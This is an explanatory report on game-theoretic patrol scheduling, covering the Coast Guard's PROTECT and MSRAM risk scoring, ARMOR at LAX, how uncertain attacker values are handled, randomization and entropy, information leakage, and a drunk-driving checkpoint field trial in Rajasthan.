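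The shortcut assumes that the attacker values each target as much as the analysts fear losing it. If the analysts rate a fuel terminal above a famous old warship because its loss would cost more, the modeled attacker also prefers the terminal. A real attacker might prefer the warship because he cares more about photographs of the attack. He might also value publicity from a failed attack, which the designers allowed for at LAX but left out here.

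The Coast Guard already had a national system for scoring such targets, the Maritime Security Risk Analysis Model (MSRAM). It would have been an obvious source for PROTECT's payoffs, but there is only indirect evidence that PROTECT used it. Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model* reports that, under PROTECT, boats returned more often to the places with the highest MSRAM risk scores. It also quotes a researcher as saying that PROTECT's displays let Coast Guard staff see how their assigned "RIN" values affected the schedule. RIN is the unit of risk in other Coast Guard calculations.

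The quality of MSRAM's scores matters even if the contractor worked independently of the model, because the Coast Guard used MSRAM to judge whether PROTECT was sending boats to the right places.

### The Coast Guard's risk model

MSRAM replaced a simpler tool that the Coast Guard put together in the days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The officer in charge of each port used that tool to assess the port's vulnerabilities and the possible consequences of an attack. According to the Coast Guard magazine Proceedings (2014), the results were so subjective that it was hard to draw national conclusions from them. A score of 8 in one port might have meant the same as a 5 in another.

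GAO's *Coast Guard* (2011) explains how the replacement works. Analysts score scenarios, each of which combines a target with a way of attacking it, such as a bomb in a small boat next to a ferry terminal. In 2011, the model covered more than 28,000 targets. The risk of each scenario is:

*risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*

The Coast Guard's intelligence center sets the threat scores, based on what it knows of terrorist groups' intentions, capabilities and preferred regions. Local staff have to use these scores as they are, but they supply the values for vulnerability and consequence themselves. Vulnerability depends on how hard the attack would be without any security, how likely the existing security is to stop it, and how well the target would withstand it. Consequence includes deaths and injuries, direct and indirect economic losses, environmental damage, and harm to national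 security and national symbols.

To add up such different harms, the model converts them into consequence points, each equal to a loss of $1 million to the American public. A life counts as $6.3 million, so an attack that would kill 100 people scores 630 points for the deaths, the same as an attack that would do $630 million of damage to a refinery. This exchange rate is part of the objective, and the Coast Guard took it from peer-reviewed research.

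This procedure has the most thorough checks of those described here. The program suggests a range for each score and gives benchmarks for similar targets. It also includes calculators, such as one for the number of people an explosion would kill. Every year, staff at district, area and national level review the scores. If a score is more than two standard deviations from the national average for that kind of target and attack, the local office must change it or justify it. Headquarters usually accepts the justification. Officials in one area told GAO that reviewers had questioned a small port's high scores, then accepted them when they learned that the state's energy imports depended on the port.

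This kind of check catches unusual scores. If everyone makes the same mistake, the national average contains it too, and no score stands out.

GAO's auditors interviewed officials in all 35 of the Coast Guard's regional commands, called sectors. In 20 sectors, officials said that assessing consequences could be difficult and was often subjective and uncertain. Indirect economic effects were especially hard to estimate, because this requires knowing how supply chains work and how quickly an industry would recover. The port security specialists who fill in the scores said that this was often beyond their training. Yet these effects can change a target's rank a lot. In 19 sectors, officials said that they lacked the time to do the yearly assessments properly, and many thought the quality of their data suffered. The specialists had other duties, and some companies didn't want to share details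 of their plants.

GAO concluded that the model generally met the government's criteria for risk assessments, but that the Coast Guard had not told decision makers how uncertain the results were. A commander therefore couldn't tell whether small changes in the scores would reorder the list of the port's riskiest targets. GAO reports that the Coast Guard had added estimates of uncertainty by September 2014. The Coast Guard did not carry out a further recommendation to open the model to more outside review, because its validation process was already large and expensive.

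### When the threat depends on the patrols

The most serious criticism of the formula is that it treats threat, its first term, as a fixed number that the intelligence center can estimate in advance. Terrorists choose their targets partly by looking at the defenses, so the threat to one target rises when patrols move to another. GAO cites a 2008 article by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, who argued that directly estimating the probabilities of an intelligent adversary's actions can give ambiguous or mistaken results. He recommended modeling how adversaries pursue their goals. The US National Research Council also raised the problem that year in a report on bioterrorism. In its own 2011 guidance, the Department of Homeland Security warned analysts to be careful about multiplying the three terms, because each can affect the others.

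Suppose, for example, that one boat has to protect a ferry and a fuel dock. A successful attack would cause a loss of 10 at the ferry or 8 at the dock, and any attack succeeds unless the boat is there. Analysts put the threat at 80% for the ferry and 20% for the dock, so the formula gives a risk of 8 for the ferry and 1.6 for the dock, 9.6 in total. If the boat stays at the ferry all day, the formula's total falls to 1.6, a reduction of 83%. But an attacker who sees the boat there will go to the dock, and the loss will be 8.

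A security game calculates the threat to each target, so it doesn't need the 80% and 20% as inputs. It calculates where the attacker would go under each coverage from the consequences, assuming that he wants to do as much harm as possible. In this example, the best plan puts the boat at the ferry five-ninths of the time, which reduces the worst loss to 4.44.

That advantage partly disappears if someone enters risk scores as the values in the game. The threat then counts twice, once in the scores and again when the program works out the attacker's choice. The middle row of the table shows the result of using 8 and 1.6 as the values of the two targets, with losses calculated from the real consequences of 10 and 8.

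| Plan | Coverage of ferry, dock | Loss at ferry | Loss at dock | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with fixed threat | 1, 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Game using risk scores as values | 5/6, 1/6 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Game using consequences as values | 5/9, 4/9 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 4.44 |

Whether the middle plan is a mistake depends on what the analysts meant by "threat." If they meant that this attacker cares far more about ferries than about fuel, whatever the defenses, then 8 and 1.6 are reasonable payoffs for him. With a tiny shift of coverage toward the dock, he will attack the ferry, and the defender will lose only about 1.67. But if they meant that most past plots had involved ferries, perhaps because nobody was guarding them, the scores describe his response to old patrols and don't belong in the game. An agency that just asks its experts to score "threat" may well get a mixture of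 the two.

Vulnerability has the same problem. In MSRAM, it includes the chance that existing security, including the Coast Guard's own patrols, will stop an attack, so a well-patrolled pier gets a low score. If a game used this score as the pier's value, the resulting schedule would move boats away from the pier, even though the score was low only because the boats were there. MSRAM can also calculate a target's risk without the Coast Guard's efforts, which would avoid this error. IRIS combines threat, vulnerability and consequence scores into its payoffs, but Tsai and colleagues don't say whether the threat and vulnerability scores reflect existing defenses. The factors that An and colleagues mention for PROTECT are all consequences, which is the safer choice.

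The Coast Guard knew about the problem of shifting threats, which Cooper's *United States Coast Guard Risk Management Overview* lists among the difficulties, along with a heavy reliance on expert judgment. But the slides' estimate of how much the Coast Guard reduces the risk from waterside attacks on vessels doesn't account for these shifts. The experts rated how well each activity works by choosing one of seven bands, the widest of which ("substantial") runs from 25% to 75%.

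The calculation starts with 1,000 points of risk, 700 at targets that the Coast Guard protects directly and 300 at others. Boarding suspect boats, using force against them and responding after an attack reduce both figures, while escorts reduce only the first. The total falls by 319 points, or 32%, and escorts account for a little over 90 of those points. But the calculation doesn't account for attackers switching targets. If they can see which ships have escorts, they can choose one without, and some or all of those 90 points will shift to other targets.

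A related formula, which the government used to divide port security grants among ports, had the opposite fault. GAO found that its vulnerability score did not change when a port improved its security, even with the help of earlier grants. According to GAO, the agency in charge replied in 2014 that it could not fix this because it lacked the resources to measure the improvements at every port each year, and because MSRAM could not assess projects that protect several sites at once.

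Coast Guard officials told GAO's auditors in 2011 that they agreed about adaptive attackers and were working on a prototype model that might account for them. PROTECT already accounted for them, but only within one port. If its patrols lead an attacker to choose a less protected harbor over Boston, that is a success in the game. MSRAM covers both harbors, but its threat scores for the second one stay the same until the intelligence center changes them.

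## Handling values that are uncertain, wrong or in conflict

However an agency elicits its values, some of the numbers will be wrong. In the three-target example, A, B and C are worth 10, 4 and 2, and the best plan puts the one patrol at A on 5/7 of days and at B on 2/7. Suppose an analyst enters 8 for B instead of 4. The program again sets the expected losses at A and B equal:

10(1 − *a*) = 8(1 − *b*), with *b* = 1 − *a*

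10 − 10*a* = 8*a*

*a* = 10/18 ≈ 0.56, and so *b* ≈ 0.44

C still gets no patrol coverage. The true expected loss at B is now 4 × 0.56, or 2.22, which is lower than before. At A it is 10 × 0.44, or 4.44. The attacker goes to A, and the worst loss has risen from 2.86 to 4.44.

The harm falls on A, whose value was right, because there is only one patrol and B's extra days are taken from the other targets. Setting a target's value too high makes that target safer and the others more dangerous, and setting it too low does the opposite. If the analyst enters 2 for B, the patrol spends 82% of its time at A and 9% at each of the others, and the attacker goes to B, where the expected loss is 3.64.

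The schedule alone doesn't show which number is wrong, because coverage depends only on the ratios between the values. Entering 5 for A and the correct 4 for B would give the same coverage as entering 10 and 8. Small errors do limited damage here, partly because the game is zero-sum. For example, overstating B by 10% raises the worst loss by 7%. If the attacker has values of his own, a tiny error can greatly increase the loss.

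### When the attacker wants something else

PROTECT's zero-sum game assumes that the attacker values each target as the agency does, while ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS gave the attacker separate payoffs. An invented example illustrates the risk of each choice: one boat guards a fuel terminal and a famous old warship, and the agency would lose 10 from an attack on the terminal or 4 from an attack on the ship.

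In the zero-sum version, the attacker's values are also 10 and 4. The boat spends 5/7 of its time at the terminal, and the expected loss from an attack on either target is 2.86.

Now suppose intelligence officers believe that the attacker mainly wants dramatic photographs. They put the terminal's value to him at 3 and the ship's at 10, and count a failed attack as 0. The agency would much rather he attacked the ship, so the best plan guards the ship as heavily as possible without driving him to the terminal. If *t* is the terminal's coverage, he is indifferent when:

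3(1 − *t*) = 10*t*, which gives *t* = 3/13 ≈ 0.23

By convention, the attacker then picks the ship, and the agency's expected loss is 4 × 0.23, or 0.92, a third of the zero-sum figure. But if the terminal is really worth 3.1 to him, he will attack it, and the expected loss will be 10 × 0.77, or 7.69.

The zero-sum plan has the same expected loss at both targets, so no mistake about the attacker's wishes can push the loss above 2.86. Shieh and colleagues saw the same effect when they added random errors to the attacker's payoffs in the Boston game. The defender's average result improved, because an attacker whose values differ from hers will sometimes choose a target that hurts her less. The drawback of the zero-sum plan is that the agency gains nothing from good intelligence.

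This protection depends on the agency's own values, so it would not have helped with the inflated B. The guarantee also does not fully apply to PROTECT, which assumed an attacker who sometimes picks worse targets, so its coverage was not exactly the safest one.

Recent theory suggests that the fragility of the 0.92 plan is common. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) studied general games in which one player commits first. They proved that, for almost every set of payoffs, if the leader's best strategy involves randomizing, the follower has another reply that is equally good for the follower but worse for the leader. The result does not apply to zero-sum games. It may not strictly apply to security games either, because the proof lets the payoff for every combination of actions vary freely, whereas a security game has only two payoffs per player at each target. The warship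 example does, however, have the weakness the theorem describes.

In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in a simulated computer network where the defender places decoys among 16 devices. Several devices were copies of one another, and the standard solution left five of them equally attractive to the attacker. The defender's predicted payoff was −76.92, assuming the attacker would pick the one she preferred. Attackers who chose with a little randomness split their attacks among the five, and she got about −77.4. With an older system for scoring the devices' vulnerabilities, the predicted payoff was −63.1 and the result was near −80.

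Planning for a slightly erratic attacker avoided most of this loss. In the first game it raised the defender's payoff by 0.03 to 0.49 points, but lowered it by 0.12 to 0.24 against some attackers who nearly always chose the best target. These differences are small, and both the network and its attackers were simulated. The larger gap in the second game is more useful because it shows that a program's predicted payoff can be much too high when it depends on how the attacker breaks ties.

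### Several types of attacker

If officers can't agree on what the attacker wants, they can enter each view as a separate attacker type and give it a probability, as the LAX police did with ARMOR. The program then minimizes the average loss, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose that with probability *p* the attacker shares the agency's values, and otherwise he prefers the ship, with values of 3 and 10. For any terminal coverage *t* between 3/13 and 5/7, the first type attacks the terminal and the second attacks the ship, so the expected loss is:

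*p* × 10(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*) × 4*t*

Each extra unit of *t* changes this by 4 − 14*p*. If *p* is above 2/7, more coverage of the terminal always helps, so the best plan is *t* = 5/7. If *p* is below 2/7, less coverage is always better, so the best plan is *t* = 3/13. The best coverage therefore stays at 71% for every *p* from 29% to 100%, then drops to 23% as *p* falls past 2/7.

In ARMOR's sensitivity test, Pita and colleagues found the same coverage for all but extreme mixes of two adversary types. This is normal, because the best coverage tends to stay the same as the mix changes and then change abruptly. The test shows that no such change occurred in that game while the probability of one type was between 0.1 and 0.9. With other payoffs, one could occur at 0.3, and police who estimated the probability at 0.35 when it was really 0.2 would then use the wrong plan.

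A separate experiment in the paper offers a likely reason for the long flat stretch. With two checkpoints, the number used in the sensitivity test, the second type of attacker preferred not to attack. If both tests used the same payoffs, the best plan deterred the second type and was otherwise aimed at the first. How often each type appeared would then hardly matter, unless one type never appeared.

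The test varied only the probabilities, so it does not measure the effect of errors in either type's payoffs. It also used only two types, so it is weak evidence about the schedules that ARMOR actually produced.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Probabilities for attacker types are hard to estimate, particularly for terrorism, where there are few past cases to learn from. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, ask experts only for the lowest and highest value that each of the attacker's payoffs could have. The defender then chooses the coverage with the best worst-case outcome.

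For a given coverage, the calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the lowest and highest expected payoff that the attacker could have at each target.
2. Take the largest of the lowest payoffs. He can be sure of getting at least this much somewhere, so he will never attack a target whose highest payoff is below it. Every other target is a possible choice.
3. Find the possible choice that would be worst for the defender. Her payoff there is what this coverage guarantees.

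Suppose the officers say that the terminal is worth between 2 and 4 to the attacker and the ship between 8 and 12. His highest payoff at the terminal is then 4(1 − *t*), and his lowest at the ship is 8*t*. He won't choose the terminal if 8*t* exceeds 4(1 − *t*), which happens when *t* is above 1/3. The table compares the agency's expected loss when *t* is set just above 1/3 with its expected loss under the two earlier plans.

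| Plan | Terminal coverage | Best guesses right (3 and 10) | Worst case within the ranges | Attacker shares the agency's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.23 | 0.92 | 7.69 | 7.69 |
| Ranges | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| Zero-sum | 0.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Moving a tenth of the boat's time to the terminal leaves the agency 0.41 worse off if the best guesses are right and 6.36 better off in the worst case. The change is worthwhile if the ranges can be trusted. But if the officers are completely wrong about the photographs, the new plan is nearly as bad as the first one. Experts tend to be asked for ranges when they know little, and a range that is too narrow makes a plan look safer than it is.

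In 200 randomly generated games, Kiekintveld and colleagues found that planning for ranges of attacker payoffs reduced the defender's payoff only slightly when the attacker's payoffs matched the values she would otherwise have assumed. The method also solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact method took for 300. It tries a level of payoff for the defender and checks whether she has enough patrols to guarantee it. For most targets, she can provide either enough coverage to make an attack there tolerable or enough to make the attacker look elsewhere, and the program picks whichever requires less.

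### Regret and the next question for the expert

That model uses ranges only for the attacker's payoffs. It treats the defender's payoffs as exact, although the opening example shows that they can be wrong too. Worst-case planning handles such errors badly. If analysts can't say whether B is worth 4 or 8, the worst case is 8, so the agency would enter 8 and end up with the plan that exposed A.

Regret offers a less cautious rule. The regret of a plan, for given values, is how much worse it does than the best plan for those values. Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. If B is worth 4, the best possible loss is 2.86, and if it is worth 8, the best is 4.44. Between those two plans, A is the weak point if B is worth 4, and B is the weak point if it is worth 8. The regrets are therefore:

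*if B is worth 4:* 10(1 − *a*) − 2.86

*if B is worth 8:* 8*a* − 4.44

The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *a* ≈ 0.64.

| Plan | Coverage of A | Loss (regret) if B is worth 4 | Loss (regret) if B is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter 4 | 0.71 | 2.86 (0) | 5.71 (1.27) |
| Enter 8 | 0.56 | 4.44 (1.59) | 4.44 (0) |
| Minimax regret | 0.64 | 3.56 (0.71) | 5.15 (0.71) |

In a case this simple, using the midpoint, 6, does almost as well, with a largest regret of 0.89. The rule matters more when many payoffs are uncertain at once.

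*Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) applies minimax regret to uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs. In its example, the defender has one patrol for three targets and knows only that a successful attack is worth between 0 and 10 to the attacker and a failed one between −4 and 0.

| Target | Defender's payoff if covered | Defender's payoff if uncovered |
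|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 |

Worst-case planning puts the patrol at target 1 every day, because that is the only way to guarantee a payoff of at least −6. Yet guarding target 1 barely helps. If the attacker wants only target 2 and doesn't mind being caught, the defender gets −6. She could have got 5 by guarding target 2, so her regret is 11. The minimax-regret plan guards target 1 34% of the time, target 2 44% and target 3 22%. It gives her −1.16 against the same attacker, and its largest regret is about 6.2. However, its guaranteed payoff is slightly lower, at −6.66 instead of −6.

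If the largest regret is still too high, the agency can question its experts again. Nguyen and colleagues use regret to choose what to ask. Each question is whether the attacker's payoffs at one target, one for success and one for failure, lie above or below the middle of their ranges, so there are four possible answers. For every target, the program calculates how far each answer would reduce the minimax regret. The agency then asks about the target with the largest average reduction, and repeats the process until the regret is acceptable or the budget for questions runs out.

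This saves experts from refining numbers that don't affect the schedule. In the warship example, the plan for ranges depends only on the terminal's highest value and the ship's lowest. Learning that the ship was worth at most 9 to the attacker, rather than at most 12, would not change the schedule. Learning that it was worth at least 10 would reduce the guaranteed loss from 1.33 to 1.14.

In simulated games with five targets, this way of choosing questions reduced regret faster than the alternatives, but it took about 20 times as long to run and was impractical with 20 targets. A quicker approximation still did better than asking about targets at random. The simulated experts always answered correctly, whereas real experts will sometimes be wrong. *Making the most of our regrets*, by Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, later extended the approach to wildlife protection. Its co-authors included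 staff of the Uganda Wildlife Authority.

### Inferring what the attacker wants

An expert has to think in payoffs even to answer a question about the middle of a range. Ranking targets is easier, and it avoids the problem the GUARDS designers warned about, where staff rate every target as equally terrible. In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) infer the attacker's priorities from rankings.

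One method assumes that a city's appeal to a terrorist is a weighted sum of features such as population and expected property loss. An expert lists the cities he thinks are most and least attractive, and a program finds the range of weights that would produce such a list. The sum also includes one unspecified feature, which represents anything that matters to the attacker but isn't in the data, and accounts for whatever the known features can't explain.

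Wang and Bier tried this on ten US urban areas with two made-up experts. The second expert ranked Chicago, Los Angeles, New York, Houston and Boston highest and Philadelphia lowest. With only population and property loss in the model, the blank feature received 40% of the weight, and Philadelphia got a fairly large share of the defense budget because many people live there. When the researchers added air departures and bridge traffic, the blank feature's weight fell to 18%, and the budget matched the expert's ranking much more closely.

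The blank feature is the most useful part of the method, because a large weight on it is a sign that the agency's list of features is missing something. The agency can't use it to check whether the expert is right about terrorists. A ranking also doesn't show how much more attractive one city is than the next. The model calculates those differences from its features, which are on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a city's expected property loss always adds the same amount of appeal. A different scale could give different weights from the same rankings. An expert might also rank a city low because it is already well defended, which would bring back the double counting that affects threat scores.

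The agency may also have to infer the attacker's attitude to risk. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) considers payoffs that depend on conditions nobody knows when the players make their choices. In tests with data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more places, and the best patrols shifted in response. Planning for the players' attitudes to risk could improve the defender's result, but the agency would have to estimate how much the attacker dislikes risk, and that estimate could be wrong.

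### Goals that have no common unit

Sometimes an agency knows its values well enough but can't put them on one scale. *An extended study on multi-objective security games* (Brown, An and colleagues, 2012) uses the example of the Los Angeles metro, where the sheriff's department guarded 70 stations against fare evaders, criminals and terrorists. Fare evasion cost the system an estimated $5 million a year, and there were 1,216 serious crimes in 2010. Fare evaders may favor crowded stations, criminals quiet ones, and terrorists those with economic or symbolic importance.

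ARMOR's method would average over the three groups, weighting each by the probability of meeting it. This requires the department to know the probabilities and to express lost fares, robberies and bombings in the same unit. It also produces only one schedule, so nobody sees what the department gave up to get it.

Brown and colleagues instead give the department a separate objective for each type of attacker. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The program discards dominated plans. The rest form the Pareto frontier, where the department can improve one objective only by giving up some of another. To find these plans, the program maximizes one objective while holding the others above set minimums, then changes the minimums and repeats.

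In a hypothetical case, one patrol divides its time between a busy station and a quiet one. Unchecked fare evaders would cost $6,000 a day at the busy station or $2,000 at the quiet one. Unchecked criminals would commit two crimes a month at the busy station or six at the quiet one. Each group goes wherever its expected gain is larger.

| Time at the busy station | Fares lost per day | Crimes per month | On the frontier? |
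|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,800 | 5.4 | No |
| 75% | $1,500 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 50% | $3,000 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 25% | $4,500 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 10% | $5,400 | 1.8 | No |

The first and last plans are the wrong choice however a department weighs crime against fares. Between 25% and 75%, the choice depends on the department's priorities.

A weighted sum would hide most of these options. Along the frontier, saving $1,000 a day in fares means one more crime a month. If the department values preventing that crime at more than $1,000 a day, the program recommends 25%, and if it values it at less, the program recommends 75%. It would never single out the even split, which many officials might prefer.

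The sheriff's department told the researchers that it wanted a set of alternatives to choose from. Choosing one still means judging how much crime to accept to recover a given amount in fares. That judgment may be easier when officials can see the trade-offs than when they must decide in advance how to weigh crime against fares. But the paper's experiments measure how quickly and accurately the algorithms find the frontier of possible trade-offs, and don't test whether officials make better choices with it.

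Without the probabilities, the frontier shows how well each plan would do against a terrorist if one came, but not how rarely that happens compared with fare evasion, which happens every day. Officials have to use their own judgment to allow for this difference. And because the method has only one objective per type of attacker, somebody must still combine the different harms from an attack into a single payoff before the program can start. A bombing, for example, kills people, damages property and frightens passengers away.

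## Deciding how unpredictable patrols should be

The values determine how often a patrol should be at each target, but not in what order it should visit them. In the three-target example, the best plan puts the one patrol at A on 5/7 of days and at B on 2/7. A fixed week, with Monday to Friday at A and the weekend at B, would match these frequencies, but an attacker who knew the timetable would strike A on a Saturday and inflict a loss of 10. If the program instead draws each day's post at random with these probabilities, the attacker can't expect to inflict a loss of more than 2.86.

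Shuffling the order of each week's patrols solves only part of the problem if the number of days at each site is fixed. A supervisor might well require exactly five days at A and two at B each week, to make sure that B gets its share. An attacker who watches from Monday to Saturday can then work out where the patrol will be on Sunday. In two weeks out of seven it will be at B, so he attacks A and inflicts a loss of 10. In the other five it will be at A, so he attacks B and inflicts a loss of 4. The average loss is 5.71, twice the figure for independent daily draws, because with independent draws he can't use the first six days to predict the seventh.

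### Patterns in handmade schedules

The LAX police told Pita and colleagues that they alternated their road checkpoints before ARMOR. Tambe told Lo in *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* that six roads lead into the airport. If a fair draw decides each day which road gets a single checkpoint, a driver has a one-in-six chance of meeting it on any road. Under strict alternation, the chance is zero on the road that had the checkpoint yesterday.

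Strict alternation also prevents any road from having the checkpoint on more than half of all days, whereas A in the three-target example needs the patrol on five days in seven. Pita and colleagues cite Willem Wagenaar's 1972 survey of experiments on how people randomize. People in such experiments commonly make the mistake of switching too often, and strict alternation forces a switch every day.

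An and colleagues found a different pattern in Boston, where Coast Guard visits peaked on the fifth day of the week and dipped on the second. The dip disappeared once PROTECT drew up the schedules.

Patterns like these matter if someone watches long enough to find them. James Butts, who ran law enforcement at the Los Angeles airports, said in Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* that terrorists can spend 18 to 36 months observing a target. The article also describes an unplanned pattern, in which officers searched airport employees less often when they had more discretion over which cars to search. After ARMOR took away much of that discretion, employees, who "weren't used to being searched," were stopped more often. Anyone with an employee's pass could have exploited the earlier pattern.

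### Entropy as an objective

Entropy is the standard measure of how unpredictable a random choice is. If the options have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then:

*entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)*

One bit of entropy is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A plan that always puts the guard at A has 0 bits, the best plan in the three-target example has 0.86, and a plan that covers all three targets equally has 1.58, the maximum.

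This formula can't distinguish the fixed week from daily draws if it uses only the overall frequencies, because those are the same. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2022) uses the entropy rate, which is the long-run average of new uncertainty per step. The fixed week has a rate of 0 bits per day, because anyone who knows the pattern can predict every day. The shuffled week has a rate of 0.63, and daily draws have the full 0.86.

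Maximizing entropy alone would be a mistake, since equal coverage has the highest entropy but also the highest worst loss of the plans compared earlier. Praveen Paruchuri, whose doctoral dissertation at the University of Southern California led to ARMOR, worked with colleagues on a compromise that maximizes entropy only among plans whose expected reward stays above a set minimum. The method needs no model of the attacker, so it suits an agency that knows only that someone may be watching. Later researchers have extended it. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) solves a similar problem for a decision maker with noisy sensors.

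The agency has to set the minimum. A lemma in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) implies that adding entropy to the objective with a suitable weight can produce the same plans. To choose that weight, the agency must still decide how much performance to give up for unpredictability.

In the three-target example, suppose the defender will accept a worst loss of up to 3.5, instead of 2.86, in return for the most random plan possible. Coverage of A must then be at least 0.65, and the most random plan splits the remaining 0.35 equally between B and C. The last column of the table repeats the earlier error, in which someone enters 2 for C when the loss from an attack there would really be 6.

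| Plan | Coverage of A, B, C | Entropy in bits | Worst loss | Worst loss if C is really worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Best coverage | 0.71, 0.29, 0 | 0.86 | 2.86 | 6 |
| Most random with a loss of at most 3.5 | 0.65, 0.175, 0.175 | 1.28 | 3.5 | 4.95 |
| Equal coverage | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

If the values are right and the attacker knows the coverage, the extra randomness leaves the defender 0.64 worse off with no benefit. It helps only if something in the model is wrong, such as C's value. An agency that knows which values are doubtful can protect itself at a smaller loss with the ranges or regret methods described earlier, so extra randomness is useful for guarding against errors that nobody has identified.

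ARMOR's objective doesn't include entropy, so its schedules are random only to the extent that randomness helps against the attacker in the model. PROTECT adds entropy without changing any target's coverage. It treats patrols with the same activities in the same areas as equal, whatever their order. After choosing a set of visits, it picks one of the possible orders with equal probability. For example, if a set has a probability of 0.3 and a crew could make the visits in six orders, each order has a probability of 0.05. This adds 2.6 bits of uncertainty about the route. An and colleagues call this a first step, because researchers had not yet worked out how best to make surveillance harder.

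### What an attacker can infer from one sighting

So far, we have assumed that the attacker knows the probabilities but nothing about today's draw. In practice, he may be able to see whether one target has a guard before he attacks. That gives him information about the other targets too, because a guard who is in one place can't be in another.

*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a zero-sum game that has four targets and two guards. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender's payoff is 1 if the target is guarded and −2 if it isn't. For targets 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. The best coverage probabilities are 2/3 for each of the first two targets and 1/3 for each of the others, which give the defender an expected payoff of 0 wherever the attacker strikes. The table compares three ways of placing the guards, first against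 an attacker who sees nothing and then against one who can see whether target 1 is guarded.

| Plan | Pairs of targets with guards | Payoff if he sees nothing | Payoff if he sees target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed pairs | 1 and 2 (2/3), 3 and 4 (1/3) | 0 | −1.33 |
| All six pairs | 1 and 2 (10/27), 3 and 4 (1/27), each other pair (4/27) | 0 | −0.89 |
| Target 1 always guarded | 1 and 2 (5/9), 1 and 3 (2/9), 1 and 4 (2/9) | −0.33 | −0.33 |

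The first two plans have the same coverage. With fixed pairs, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are empty. With all six pairs in use, he still has to guess where the other guard is. The third plan is the best if he can see target 1. It puts a guard there every day, so he learns nothing by looking, but it leaves the defender 0.33 worse off if nobody was looking.

Finding the best plan is computationally hard (NP-hard), even when the attacker can see only one target. In tests with checkpoint payoffs from LAX, an attacker who could see one target did much more damage, and planning for this leak prevented only about a third of the extra loss.

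Some leakage is unavoidable. With two patrols in the three-target example, exactly one target is empty each day. An attacker who can check A before choosing a target raises the expected loss from 1.18 to 2.35, and the defender can't prevent this by reshuffling the schedules, because only one mix produces the best coverages. In *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017) prove more generally that if the defender uses all her patrols, seeing any target that is only sometimes guarded reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the rest.

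The usual algorithms make this worse because they save time by building a plan from as few schedules as possible, and having fewer schedules makes it easier to tell which one is in use. In one of the 2017 paper's examples, two rangers patrol four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, and three schedules are enough to give every area its proper coverage. But a poacher who checks one particular area in the morning can always identify an area that will be empty in the afternoon.

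The maximum-entropy method keeps the best coverage and chooses, from all the mixes of schedules that produce it, the one with the highest entropy. The defender does no worse by this choice against an attacker who sees nothing. In simulated air marshal games with 100 flights, the standard algorithm used 53 schedules on average, while the maximum-entropy method drew 100,000 schedules, of which 99,997 were different. In patrol games with nine areas and nine time steps, the method kept the attacker's payoff close to what he would get without any leaked information, even when he could see six of the nine areas at the start. This is because a patrol's first position is little help in predicting where it will be much later. When the method was published, it was in pre-deployment testing for the air marshals' software.

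An agency could instead guess which target the attacker watches and plan for that. In the 2017 tests, this worked better than maximum entropy only when the guess was accurate. It did worse when the defender had the wrong probabilities, or when the attacker tricked her into moving guards to a place he didn't care about by making her think he was watching it. Maximum entropy doesn't depend on such a guess, which is a good reason to prefer it.

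### A field trial of fixed and rotating checkpoints

The results above come from calculations and simulations. The best field evidence on whether people learn a predictable patrol's pattern and avoid it comes from a randomized trial of drunk-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan, which used no AI system. Local police chiefs named the three best places to catch drunk drivers, and researchers drew the rotation in advance.

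Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, report on a pilot with 40 police stations in 2010 and a main trial with 183 in 2011. They assigned 76 stations to a control group. Of the other 147, some held every checkpoint at the best of three sites, where possible on the same day each week, and the rest rotated among all three sites on random days. Stations held one, two or three checkpoints a week, from 7 to 10 p.m., for between one and three months. Such checkpoints had been extremely rare before the trials, and surveyors saw only seven in 925 nights at control stations.

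The table shows how nighttime accidents and deaths changed, relative to the control group, during the campaign and the 90 days after it. The percentages for fixed sites follow from the paper's estimates.

| Stations | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All with checkpoints | −17% | −25% |
| Rotating sites | −35% | −36% (*p* < 0.08) |
| Fixed sites | −8%, not significant | −22%, not significant |

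The paper's abstract gives 17% and 25% as the effects of the rotating sites, but its tables show that these are averages over both groups. The figures by type of site cover only checkpoints run by a station's own officers. Special teams from a reserve force ran some other checkpoints, and including those brings the reduction in accidents at rotating sites to about 30%. J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, gives 29% in its summary, *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. The difference between rotating and fixed sites is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

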